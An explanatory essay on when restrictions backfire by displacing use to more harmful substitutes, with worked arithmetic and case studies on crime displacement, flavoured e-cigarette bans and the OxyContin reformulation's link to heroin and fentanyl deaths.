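# Does Restricting a Capability Push People Toward Worse, Older Substitutes?

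## What the claim says and how to test it

A restriction is any ban, limit, treaty, export control or product change that makes a capability harder to get or use. Opponents of a restriction often argue that it will not end the activity, because people who lose the new tool will go back to an older one that is less precise, less supervised or more harmful. For instance, smokers who can no longer buy flavoured e-cigarettes may return to cigarettes. The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, left its users to look for other models. The older tool that people return to is a legacy substitute. A restriction backfires when substitutes add more harm than the restriction prevents.

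This claim is about what people will do, so it can hold for some restrictions and not others. It is true only if four conditions are met. People must still want what the restricted thing gave them. They must be able to get a substitute, which depends on its price, their skill and whether they know where to find it. The substitute must do more harm per use than the thing it replaces. And the rule must leave the substitute unrestricted, or nearly so. The third condition is easy to overlook because "older" sounds like "worse". If the substitute is no more harmful than the restricted thing, even complete switching cannot raise total harm, so the restriction has not backfired, even if it is useless.

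### The backfire condition

Let *h*₁ be the harm per unit of the restricted thing and *h*₂ the harm per unit of the substitute. Let *d* be the displacement rate, the share of the prevented use that reappears as use of the substitute. Each prevented unit removes *h*₁ of harm and adds, on average, *d* × *h*₂. The restriction therefore backfires when

*d* × *h*₂ > *h*₁

Dividing both sides by *h*₂ gives *d* > *h*₁ / *h*₂. That ratio is the harm of the restricted thing relative to its substitute, and it is also the break-even displacement rate. If a product does a tenth of the harm of its substitute, banning it backfires once more than 10% of the prevented use shifts to the substitute. If it does half the harm, the threshold is 50%.

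Suppose a town bans a new type of gas heater. Ten thousand households own one, and the heaters injure 2 people per 1,000 households each winter, or 20 in all. The ban does not cover the old paraffin heater, which injures 5 per 1,000. Every household obeys, 30% buy paraffin heaters, and the rest wear thicker jumpers. The 3,000 paraffin heaters injure 15 people, so the ban removes 20 injuries and adds 15, a net reduction of 5. The gas heater's injury rate is 2/5 of the paraffin heater's, so the break-even point is 40% of households switching to paraffin.

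| Displacement rate | Households that switch to paraffin | Injuries added | Net change in injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 10 | −10 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 15 | −5 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 20 | 0 |
| 60% | 6,000 | 30 | +10 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 50 | +30 |

At a displacement rate of 30%, the ban loses three quarters of its intended benefit, a loss called leakage. A ban with this much leakage still reduces injuries, but it may not be worth imposing.

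The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are harder to get right. Both sides of the comparison must use the same unit. If paraffin heaters are so weak that a household needs two, harm should be counted per heated household, not per heater. The households that switch may also differ from the average. If they are mostly poor families in small, badly ventilated flats, paraffin will injure more than 5 per 1,000 of them, and the break-even point drops. The condition also counts only harm, so it leaves out how cold the households that went without heaters are. Anyone deciding on the ban should consider that separately.

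### What people do instead

Some people take up a legacy substitute. Others find a new substitute, one that did not exist or that few people used before the restriction, such as a drug designed to fall outside a ban. Others evade the rule and keep using the restricted thing. Some give up the activity.

All four can happen at once. Suppose that in the same town 3,000 households buy paraffin heaters, 2,000 keep their gas heaters illegally, 4,000 go without, and 1,000 buy a pellet stove that a manufacturer launched to get around the ban and that injures 4 people per 1,000 households. The paraffin heaters injure 15 people, the illegal gas heaters 4 and the pellet stoves 4. The total is 23, up from 20 before the ban, so the ban has backfired. An evaluator who looked only at paraffin would wrongly conclude that the ban had reduced injuries, because it prevented 16 by stopping 8,000 households from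 using gas heaters, and paraffin added only 15.

Evasion needs to be treated separately because people who evade a restriction keep using the restricted thing. This weakens the restriction but doesn't push anyone to a substitute. It can still add harm if illegal use is more dangerous than legal use was. For example, if nobody services the illegal gas heaters and their injury rate rises from 2 to 3 per 1,000, the town's total rises to 25 injuries.

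### Two senses of "worse"

A tool can be worse because it does its job less well or because it does more harm. When the user is an attacker, the restriction is meant to leave them with a tool that works less well.

For example, a restriction might lead burglars to replace a silent electronic lock-opener with a crowbar. The opener works on 80% of attempts and each success costs the victim £1,000, so the expected harm is £800 per attempt. The crowbar works 30% of the time, for an expected loss of £300, but it also wrecks the door on every attempt. If a door costs £200, the harm per attempt is £500, and the restriction helps even if every burglar switches. If door damage and injuries to householders who wake up instead add £600, the harm per attempt is £900, and the restriction backfires when the displacement rate exceeds 800/900, or about 89%.

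"They will just use cruder tools" is an objection to a restriction only when the cruder tool's side effects outweigh its lower success rate. Supervision can matter as much as precision. The seller of a newer product may keep records and be able to cut off a customer, while nobody monitors the older product that has been in sheds and cupboards for decades. Many tools have both ordinary users and attackers, and a restriction can reduce harm from attackers while increasing harm from everyone else. An estimate therefore needs, for each group, a displacement rate and the harm from both the restricted tool and its substitute.

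### Where the idea comes from

Peter Huber, an engineer and lawyer who was then a clerk at the US Supreme Court, made the general argument in a 1983 law review article, "The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation". *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) restated it for general readers. He started from the fact that American law mostly screened new hazards and set standards for old ones. Under screening, a maker needed permission first and had to prove the product acceptable, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could reject a food additive simply because nobody had shown that it was safe. Under standard-setting, businesses carried on until an agency intervened with evidence. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, had to demonstrate a "significant risk", and its rules could not threaten an industry as a whole. It estimated that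 its limit on cotton dust would leave 15% of textile workers with byssinosis, a lung disease.

The difference in cost adds to the effect of the difference in strictness. A pesticide maker who faces $20 million of licensing tests will not submit a product that would earn $19 million, however safe it is. Huber thought legislators tolerated this for political reasons, because people notice when they lose an old product but don't know about a new one that never reached them. As a result, he argued, "consumption shifts back to the old and common killers". Agencies treated new products as adding to total risk when most of them replaced something, so whether a ban reduced risk depended "entirely on what is left behind".

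This is a reason to expect the fourth condition, a rule that spares the substitute, to hold fairly often. It offers weaker support for the other three. Huber compared hazards but did not count the people who switched, and two of his examples do not clearly show a ban pushing people toward a worse, older product. The United States had banned the sweetener cyclamate and kept saccharin, while Canada had done the reverse. One country had therefore banned the safer product, but Huber could not say which. In another case, the FDA banned soft-drink bottles made of acrylonitrile, a plastic, because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink. Huber pointed out that exploding glass bottles had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year. But he also joked that plastic bottles had been a great setback for trial lawyers, which suggests that bottlers had other plastics to turn to and did not all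 go back to glass. If so, the ban led at least partly to a new substitute, and the comparison with glass is a poor guide to its effect.

Huber wanted a single agency to oversee each group of substitute products and to judge a new product against the old one it would replace. Critics replied that nobody can measure such risks, or that different kinds of risk can't be compared. He called the first reply rubbish. The second is harder to dismiss, because the backfire condition requires *h*₁ and *h*₂ to be on the same scale. If the restricted product carries a small chance of catastrophe and its substitute causes a steady number of injuries, somebody has to decide how many injuries would be as bad as that chance, and that decision may determine whether the restriction counts as backfiring.

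In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), Graham and Wiener widened the subject from bans on new products to efforts to reduce risk in general. With colleagues at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, they gathered case studies in which an attempt to reduce one risk raised another, a "countervailing risk". Some of these cases involve substitution, as when a ban on a dangerous chemical leads people to use a riskier one. Others do not, as when air pollution controls produce hazardous solid waste.

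Rules can also backfire by changing firms' incentives. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game-theoretic model to show that a weak safety standard can make an AI product less safe than it would be with no rule. If the standard applies only to firms that adapt a general-purpose AI model, the developer can cut its own safety spending and leave those firms to meet the minimum. The paper's analysis does not involve anyone switching to an older tool, and it finds that adequate standards for both the developer and the adapting firms raise safety.

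### How often displacement happens

Nobody can estimate how common a problem is from only the cases in which it occurred. Criminologists have better data, because police forces and planners have long faced the objection that crime they stop in one place will move "around the corner". Offenders can also switch to another time, target, type of offence or tactic. A change of tactic is the closest equivalent in this literature to a change of tools. Researchers call any of these shifts displacement. The opposite is diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls in places or at times that the measure did not target.

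In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing the setting so that a crime becomes harder or riskier. Most of these evaluations checked for displacement in several ways, according to *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

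| Type | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The bottom row shows the finding usually cited, that displacement is the exception and diffusion is just as common. The two are equally common overall only because of the checks on place. In every other row, including tactics, displacement turned up more often than diffusion. Few of the 49 checks on tactics came from evaluations that could reliably detect a change of method.

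The 26% figure is the share of checks that found some evidence "consistent with" displacement, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains. It is not a displacement rate, because it doesn't measure how much crime moved each time. Interviews come closer to such a rate. In a 1984 study, Bennett and Wright asked burglars what they did after something had stopped them, and 43% said they would look for another opportunity. Guerette and Bowers had usable data from only 13 evaluations on how much crime moved. In those, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented. Similarly, 3 of the 33 studies in Eck's 1993 review reported substantial displacement. A 2004 evaluation by Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield gives an example of partial displacement. After gates closed off the backs of houses, burglars eventually went in through the front more often, but burglary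 in the area still fell a great deal.

Later reviews have mostly looked at policing. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, pooled 65 studies of extra police attention to the few streets and corners where crime concentrates. Forty tests measured effects in the surrounding area. Twenty-nine leaned towards diffusion of benefits and 11 towards displacement, and only one of the 11 was statistically significant. The average spillover was a small benefit, about two thirds the size of the effect on the targeted spots. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon. Much of this work may miss displacement because of where the evaluators looked. Most of the tests that Braga and colleagues pooled covered only the immediate neighbourhood,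 so they would not detect an offender who went across town or took up internet fraud.

The result also depends on the comparison group. Many evaluators use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. If paraffin-heater sales rise by 3,500 in a town with a ban and by 500 in a similar town without one, the method attributes 3,000 sales to the ban. It assumes that sales in the two towns would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and that the ban does not affect the second town. Displacement breaks the second assumption. If police push ten robberies from a patrolled street onto the comparison street, the method credits the patrol with preventing twenty robberies when it prevented none. A study therefore has to examine separately the places where crime might have moved. *Is Crime Displacement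 Inevitable?* (Carvalho and Guerra, 2025) describes a study in Dallas that did this, where violent crime fell by 11% in the targeted spots in the first year with no sign of a move elsewhere. The paper's own study covers 3,423 surprise police roadblocks in Fortaleza, Brazil. Violent crime fell by 35% around a roadblock, rose by 6% just after it ended and then dipped again for a few days, and it did not move to blocks within 1.5 kilometres.

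The main evidence on the other side comes from Bogotá, where researchers randomly assigned extra patrols and city services among 1,919 high-crime street segments for eight months. In *Place Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) found modest direct effects and estimated that crime, especially property crime, moved to nearby streets. They could rule out a fall of more than 2–3% in total crime. Braga and colleagues' summary reports that property crime rose more on nearby streets than it fell on the patrolled ones. This implies a displacement rate above 100%, which probably reflects imprecise estimates more than thieves' actual behavior. A later reanalysis, *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024), notes that the original displacement effect was only marginally significant for property crime and not significant for violent crime.

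Even complete displacement of this kind would seldom count as backfire. A robbery one street over does about as much harm as one on the patrolled street, so the relative harm is close to one, and displacement can cancel the benefit but hardly exceed it. With drugs, weapons or software, the substitute may be several times as harmful as the original, so a displacement rate that would matter little in policing could be enough to make a restriction backfire.

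The crime research is more useful on who switches. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, suggest as one reading of their results that crimes with a sustained motive move elsewhere, while crimes of passion may not happen at all. The guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing similarly says that offenders who need money for an addiction tend to find another crime that pays for it, career criminals will learn a new method if they must, and casual offenders mostly do not bother. When police and street closures broke up a street prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved to other areas. Many had been there because it was an easy way to earn money, and they gave it up when it became harder.

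## Flavoured e-cigarettes and cigarettes

E-cigarettes heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that the user inhales. They burn no tobacco, and most experts think they do less harm than cigarettes. Since 2016 many US cities and several states have banned shops from selling them in flavours such as fruit, candy and mint, mainly because those flavours attract teenagers. These bans are the most direct test of the claim, because they restrict a newer, less harmful product while ordinary cigarettes, the older substitute, stay on sale in the same shops.

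Vapers can still buy tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes under the bans, so no one is forced back to smoking. Switching to cigarettes does not restore the lost flavours either, because federal law has prohibited every cigarette flavour except menthol since 2009. Cotti, Courtemanche and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use* that a switch to smoking is more surprising after a flavour ban than after a tax on vaping.

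### What the states banned

Minneapolis was the first large city to restrict flavours, in January 2016. More than 385 localities, seven states and Washington, DC, now have restrictions. *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the state rules differ in what they still allow to be sold.

| State | Permanent rule began | Flavoured products covered |
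|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | December 2019 | All e-cigarettes, and menthol cigarettes from June 2020 |
| Maryland | February 2020 | Cartridges and disposables only, menthol exempt |
| Rhode Island | March 2020 | All e-cigarettes |
| New Jersey | April 2020 | All e-cigarettes |
| New York | May 2020 | All e-cigarettes without FDA authorisation |
| Utah | July 2020 | All but mint and menthol, adult-only tobacco shops exempt |
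| California | December 2022 | Most tobacco products, including menthol cigarettes |

The FDA took a narrower step in early 2020, when it began to act against flavoured cartridges but not flavoured disposables. Teenagers quickly moved to disposables. ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) reports that the agency authorised fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes for the first time in May 2026. So New York's exemption now appears to cover some fruit flavours.

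Six of the seven state rules took effect within eight months, around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and just after an outbreak of vaping-related lung injuries that killed 68 people. Either event could have changed how people smoke and vape, so the studies below compare states with bans to states without them.

### How many people switched

Friedman, Liber and colleagues (2026), in *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions’ Effects on Tobacco Product Sales*, matched state and local rules to retail sales from January 2018 to March 2023. For every 0.7 mL pod (a small prefilled cartridge) that shops did not sell because of a restriction, they sold 11 to 15 more cigarettes. Most of the extra cigarettes were non-menthol, and they included brands that underage smokers favour. If one pod lasts a vaper as long as a pack of 20 lasts a smoker, the displacement rate is between 55% and 75%. But that equivalence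 is only a guess, and it varies with the strength of the liquid.

Survey data avoid the conversion because they count people. In *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use*, Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre (2024) used answers from 376,963 Americans aged 18 to 29, collected between 2016 and 2023. Their preferred estimates come from the 31 states that asked about vaping in every round. Relative to the trend in states without bans, daily vaping fell by 3.6 percentage points and daily smoking rose by 2.2, or 0.61 more daily smokers for each fewer daily vaper. When they weighted the answers to match the population, the changes were 3.4 and 3.0 points, a ratio of 0.88.

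Daily smoking among young adults in those 31 states fell from 10.2% in 2016 to 3.5% in 2023, and the estimate means that it fell more slowly where flavours were illegal. Some of the extra smokers may never have vaped daily, and may instead be people who would have quit cigarettes by switching to flavoured vapes. This doesn't affect the backfire condition, which depends only on the number of extra smokers per prevented vaper. The uncertainty in the estimates matters more, because pairing the most favourable ends of the two 95% confidence intervals gives a ratio of 0.2, and pairing the least favourable gives 1.6.

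### Whether the bans backfired

At a displacement rate of 0.61, the bans increase total harm if daily vaping is less than 61% as harmful as daily smoking. Most estimates are far lower. In 2013 an expert panel concluded that the figure was unlikely to exceed 5%, including harm to bystanders. In 2020 Allcott and Rafkin surveyed 137 tobacco researchers about the effect of vaping on quality-adjusted life expectancy, which counts years of life weighted by health. The median answer was 25% of the effect of smoking, and the mean was 37%.

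The table below applies these figures to 1,000 young adults. One unit is the harm of one daily smoker, and a plus sign means the ban added harm.

| Harm of vaping relative to smoking | Net change with 36 fewer vapers and 22 more smokers | Net change with 34 fewer vapers and 30 more smokers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +20.2 | +28.3 |
| 25% | +13.0 | +21.5 |
| 37% | +8.7 | +17.4 |
| 61% | 0 | +9.3 |
| 80% | −6.8 | +2.8 |

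Measured disease risks are less reassuring than expert opinion, though the data are more limited. *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes* (Everaert, Lardon et al., 2026) reviews the data for Belgium's Superior Health Council, which favours a flavour ban. People who vape have about 1.5 times non-smokers' risk of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and smokers have about 3.5 times that risk. Vaping therefore adds about a fifth as much risk of this disease as smoking does (0.5 versus 2.5 times non-smokers' risk).

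The evidence on heart disease is less favourable to vaping. Vapers' odds of cardiovascular disease were 0.81 times those of smokers, with a confidence interval from 0.58 to 1.14, so the two products could be equally harmful. The harm from each product is better measured against people who use neither, since they also get heart disease. Vapers' odds were 1.24 times those of non-users, which implies about 1.53 times for smokers, so vaping raises the odds by about 45% as much as smoking does. This estimate is rough, because the pooled figures behind it may come from different studies. Many vapers also used to smoke, and studies that do not fully adjust for this will overstate the harm from vaping. The relative cancer risk is unknown, because e-cigarettes only reached the world market around 2006 and tumours can take decades to appear.

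So relative harm above 61% is possible, but only if vaping is much more harmful than most experts believe. Another weakness of the table is that its figures are based on today's young smokers continuing to smoke. People who quit before 35 live almost as long as people who never smoked. If the extra smokers mostly quit in their twenties, the bans did much less damage than the table indicates.

### Was smoking already near its floor?

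Cheng and colleagues ran a similar comparison using six of the seven states, leaving out California because its ban was too recent. They estimated that the smoking rate among people aged 18 to 24 was 3.2 percentage points higher in 2023 than it would have been without the bans. However, they noted that smoking was already rare in the states with bans and may have had little room to fall further, which could account for much of the estimated difference.

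The result depends heavily on whether the declines are compared in percentage points or in proportion. Between 2019 and 2023, young adult smoking fell from 6.7% to 3.8% in the states with bans and from 12.1% to 6.3% in the others. The decline in the other states was twice as large in percentage points (5.8 against 2.9), but only slightly larger in proportion (48% against 43%). The states with bans would have had to reach 0.9% to match the other states' decline in points, which seems unlikely with or without flavours, but only 3.5% to match it in proportion. On the proportional comparison, the excess would be about 0.3 points and the displacement rate below 10%, so the bans would have reduced harm on the median expert's figure.

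Friedman and her co-authors anticipated this problem. When they excluded the ten states with the highest smoking rates from the young adult study, their results barely changed. Cheng and colleagues found that smoking rose mostly among current and former vapers, which also suggests real switching. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who both vaped and smoked, then gave up only vaping, becomes a former vaper who smokes. That raises the smoking rate among former vapers without adding a smoker. Smoking in 2023 was also 2.2 points higher than expected among young adults who had never vaped, which switching cannot explain.

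Better evidence against the floor comes from Canada. In *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products*, Davis, Friedman and Pesko (2026) measured proportional changes instead of percentage points. Cigarette sales rose by 9.6% in provinces that restricted flavours, relative to provinces that did not. Canada bans menthol cigarettes and requires plain packs, so cigarettes there should be a less tempting substitute than in the United States. Vapers could also switch to tobacco-flavoured and unflavoured e-cigarettes, whose sales in petrol stations and convenience stores more than doubled.

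Cigarette sales in New York suggest the opposite. *Changes in US and State Cigarette Sales Following Flavored Tobacco Sales Restrictions* (2024), from the CDC Foundation, a non-profit that supports the US public health agency, gives yearly changes in shop sales. Compounded from 2019 to 2023, cigarette sales fell by about 28% in New York, 24% in Rhode Island and 27% nationally. If New York had followed the national trend and then had an increase as large as Canada's, its sales would have fallen by only about 20%. These figures are not adjusted for taxes or cross-border shopping. Rhode Island's menthol sales, for instance, rose by 21% in the months after neighbouring Massachusetts banned menthol cigarettes. Still, New York's sales show no sign of a large shift to smoking across the whole population, which should have been visible in these totals.

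Comparing funders is unlikely to show who is right, since those on both sides have a position. Bloomberg Philanthropies, which pays for campaigns against tobacco use, funded the CDC Foundation's work. Two of Cotti's co-authors had a grant from a group that Philip Morris International used to fund.

### Who switches, and who never starts

New York's totals could be reconciled with the surveys if the switching happened among young people, who buy a small share of all cigarettes. Cotti and colleagues found the clearest effect at ages 18 to 20, where vaping fell by three to five points and smoking rose by 2.4 to 2.6. They found no effect on vaping at 21 and over. Cheng and colleagues found no significant change in smoking at 25 and over, although their interval for 2023 runs from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 2.1. Because people over 25 far outnumber younger people, a rise too small for the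 survey to detect could add more smokers than the whole effect on the young.

Smoking among high school students was 1.8 points above expectation in 2021 but only 0.6 points above in 2023, and the 2023 gap could be due to chance.

Supporters of the bans care most about people who would otherwise have taken up vaping. Lin, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2026), in *State-Level Flavored E-Cigarette Bans and Initiation Rates Among Youths and Adults*, followed people who had never vaped and checked whether they had tried it by the next interview. In four states with bans, the share of 18- to 24-year-olds who started vaping fell by about 6 percentage points from 10.9% before the bans, though the interval is wide (0.9 to 11.2 points). Lin and colleagues found no change among adolescents, whom the bans were chiefly meant to protect. They suggest that under-age users already get e-cigarettes through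 friends or illegal sellers, so rules for shops hardly affect them.

When a non-smoker never starts vaping, that is a clear gain, because nobody has been displaced to cigarettes. The survey estimates already include this gain up to 2023. Young adults who had not taken up vaping by then were counted as non-vapers, and most of them as non-smokers, yet daily smoking was still higher. The surveys leave out any benefit in later years, when people who never vaped avoid long-term addiction or a later move to cigarettes. "Starting" in this study also includes taking a single puff, which does far less harm than a daily habit.

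### Illegal sales

Many vapers kept their flavours by evading the rules. *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025* (Schoute, Kittle and colleagues, 2026) estimated that products without FDA authorisation made up 69.4% of e-cigarette spending in convenience stores, supermarkets and similar shops. The study used scanner data and, like most retail studies, left out vape shops and websites.

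This gap could make the estimate of 11 to 15 extra cigarettes per pod too low. If some customers moved from petrol stations to untracked vape shops, the pods they bought there are missing from the data, even though people vaped them. The bans then prevented less vaping than the study suggests, and the extra cigarettes should be divided by a smaller number of pods. Illegal sales therefore weaken the case for the bans, unless they also mean that some of the extra cigarettes have another cause. The surveys have less of this problem because they record what people use, not where they bought it.

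The Netherlands banned all e-cigarette flavours except tobacco from January 2024. Everaert and colleagues surveyed people who had vaped before the ban and reported that, nine months later, 22% had quit vaping and another 40% had cut down. Nearly half still used other flavours, often bought abroad. Six per cent said they had started smoking because of the ban, or about 27 for every 100 who quit vaping. On the median expert's figure of 25%, that is roughly break-even, before counting those who cut down. Cigarette use in the group fell overall, but the survey had no comparison group.

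### Narrower and broader rules

Maryland restricted flavoured e-cigarettes less than its neighbours did. Its rule covers prefilled cartridges and disposables, which teenagers tend to use, but exempts menthol and the refillable devices that many adults prefer. Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre estimated Maryland's effect separately and found that daily vaping fell by 1.1 percentage points, about a third as much as elsewhere, and that smoking also fell. They suggest two possible explanations: adult smokers could still move to refillable devices, or vapers who lost their fruit flavours may have taken up menthol vapes instead of cigarettes.

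Cheng and colleagues got a less favourable result for the same state. Smoking was lower than expected among Marylanders aged 25 and over, but higher among high school students and those aged 18 to 24. The two findings may be compatible. Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre pooled everyone from 18 to 29, so a fall among people in their late twenties could outweigh a rise among those aged 18 to 24. Maryland is a single state, so anything else that happened there in 2020 could be responsible for these results. Utah's similar exemptions could provide a second test, but the young adult study grouped Utah with the stricter states.

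Massachusetts and California also restricted part of the substitute, menthol cigarettes. In the year after Massachusetts banned them, its shops sold 31.6 million fewer packs of menthol cigarettes and 13.1 million more packs of other cigarettes, equal to about 41% of the lost menthol sales. Total cigarette sales fell by 17%. California's total fell by 16% in 2023. Tobacco companies there introduced cigarettes labelled "non-menthol" that contain other cooling chemicals or flavourings, and these made up for about 30% of the lost menthol sales within a year. Illegal flavoured e-cigarettes also kept selling in California, and disposables accounted for 94% of those sales, according to Truth Initiative, an anti-tobacco group.

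## Opioid controls and the drugs that replaced them

Opioids are drugs that act on the same receptors in the brain as morphine. They relieve pain and cause dependence, and in large doses they stop people breathing. They include prescription painkillers such as oxycodone and hydrocodone, as well as heroin and fentanyl, a synthetic drug about 50 times as strong as heroin. One opioid can usually replace another, and dependent users soon fall ill without one. People who lose an opioid therefore have a much stronger reason to find a replacement than vapers who lose a flavour.

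US overdose deaths from prescription opioids nearly quadrupled between 1999 and 2010. Companies and governments responded by making the pills harder to misuse and harder to get.

### The OxyContin reformulation

OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. Each tablet held a large dose and released it over 12 hours, but anyone who crushed the tablet could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the old tablet and replaced it with one that turned gummy instead of powdery when crushed. The new tablet still worked for patients who swallowed it whole, and it cost the same. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% over the next four years. Heroin deaths, which had been fairly steady for a decade, rose from 1.0 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014.

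The change reached every state at once, so researchers had no unaffected state for comparison. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead compared states by how much OxyContin misuse they had beforehand. In 2004–2009, the share of people aged 12 and over who had misused it in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new tablet pushed people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in high-misuse states such as Rhode Island, and only after 2010.

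Before 2010, a state's heroin death rate was almost uncorrelated with its rate of OxyContin misuse (0.019). By 2013, each additional standard deviation of earlier misuse was associated with 0.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000, a 47% increase on the earlier average. Extrapolating nationally, Alpert and her co-authors attributed as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to OxyContin's 2010 reformulation. States with high rates of painkiller misuse in general, but not of OxyContin misuse, had no such increase.

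In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) looked for the date between 2009 and 2011 when the trend in each monthly or quarterly series changed most sharply. For oxycodone prescriptions it was August 2010, and for heroin deaths it was September 2010. Shipments of the seven other opioids tracked by the US Drug Enforcement Administration did not turn down that quarter, so a general change in prescribing is unlikely to have caused these changes.

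### Whether the switch cost lives

The restriction backfired only if heroin deaths rose by more than painkiller deaths fell. Alpert and her co-authors found no net effect on total overdose deaths by 2013. Evans and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new tablet prevented.

The test behind that conclusion could have missed a modest rise or fall in deaths. Evans and colleagues looked for a bend in the combined death rate for heroin and other opioids and could not rule out that there was none. Their results by type of state are more informative. They sorted states by how much oxycodone pharmacies received and by how many people were already dying of heroin, which they took as a sign of how easy heroin was to buy. After 2010, combined deaths grew more slowly in states where oxycodone was common and heroin scarce, but their growth did not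 slow at all where both were common. Whether the restriction helped seems to have depended on how easily users could buy heroin.

The backfire condition helps to explain why the total barely changed. Evans and colleagues estimated that 0.15% of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. On those figures, misusing painkillers is 30% as deadly as using heroin, so the break-even displacement rate is 30%. The break-even rate was probably higher for OxyContin, because people who crush and inject pills are at greater risk than the average misuser.

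Estimates of the actual displacement rate range from below 30% to above it. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment programmes, in which 33% had replaced OxyContin with other drugs. Of those, 70% had switched to heroin, which is 23% of everyone surveyed. Only 3% of the users surveyed had stopped misusing drugs. Others presumably kept taking OxyContin, since users could still swallow more pills than prescribed, and some learned to defeat the new coating.

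The death statistics suggest a higher rate of switching. Alpert and colleagues estimated that each one-point fall in OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. One point is about 850 people in a population of 100,000, since the survey leaves out young children. At a death rate of 0.5% a year, 3.1 deaths would mean 620 heroin users, or 73% of those 850 people. If newcomers to heroin die at twice the usual rate, which is plausible because they don't know how much to take, the figure is 36%. Alpert and colleagues note that the deaths could come from a few people at high risk or many at lower risk, and they had no state data on heroin use to tell which.

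### After fentanyl arrived

Both studies leave out most of the fentanyl era. From about 2013, dealers began mixing illegally made fentanyl into heroin to stretch the supply cheaply. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) repeated the state comparison using data up to 2017.

The early result of no net change did not last. By 2017, each standard deviation of earlier OxyContin misuse was associated with 4.7 more total overdose deaths per 100,000 people. Nearly all of the increase involved synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl (4.5 per 100,000, though one death can involve several drugs). Cocaine deaths also rose, by 1.3 per 100,000, but only those that also involved a synthetic opioid. Either dealers were mixing fentanyl into cocaine or users were taking the two together. If dealers were mixing them, some of the people who died may never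 have used OxyContin.

Fentanyl raised the harm of the substitute in the backfire condition. If it tripled the yearly death rate among heroin users from 0.5% to 1.5%, the break-even displacement rate would drop from 30% to 10%, and a shift to heroin that had roughly broken even in 2012 would now cause far more deaths than it prevented. This could happen without anyone else switching, because people who had left a market with factory-fixed doses for heroin in 2010 were still buying from dealers when the dealers changed the product. An evaluation that stopped in 2013 would have missed the increase in deaths.

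The new tablet might still have saved lives by leading fewer people into addiction. Powell and Pacula looked for this effect in records of people entering treatment for the first time. First-time heroin admissions rose faster in the more exposed states, the opposite of what a fall in new addictions would produce.

The size of the national backfire is much less certain. Powell and Pacula estimated that the reformulation added 11.6 deaths per 100,000 in 2017, more than doubling the overdose rate. Their estimate uses a hypothetical country with no OxyContin misuse before 2010 as its baseline, but even Illinois had a misuse rate of 0.26%. It also implies that overdose deaths would have drifted down after 2010 without the reformulation, which they admit may result from extrapolating too far. That decline is hard to reconcile with the long-run trend. Midgette and Reuter (2024) show in *The Dynamics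 of US Drug Markets* that overdose deaths had doubled about every eight years for four decades, regardless of the policy or the drug. At that rate, deaths would have risen by about 80% between 2010 and 2017 even without the reformulation.

Geography could also bias the comparison between states. Fentanyl reached the eastern states first, where heroin came as a white powder, and later the West, where it was mostly black tar. If OxyContin misuse had also been concentrated in the East, the comparison would confuse its effects with those of fentanyl. But Powell and Pacula found that misuse differed a great deal between neighbouring states, and a high rate in one state went with slightly lower rates in its neighbours. So the finding that exposed states did worse looks fairly solid, though the national total could be far too high.

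### Other explanations for the rise in heroin

Some researchers think the switch to heroin was under way before 2010. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, an interview study, reports limited and mixed evidence on whether laws and reformulations caused the rise in heroin use, and cites several papers that date the switch earlier. Heroin deaths rose slightly from 2007. Evans and colleagues calculated that 67% of new heroin users in the years just before the reformulation had already used painkillers recreationally.

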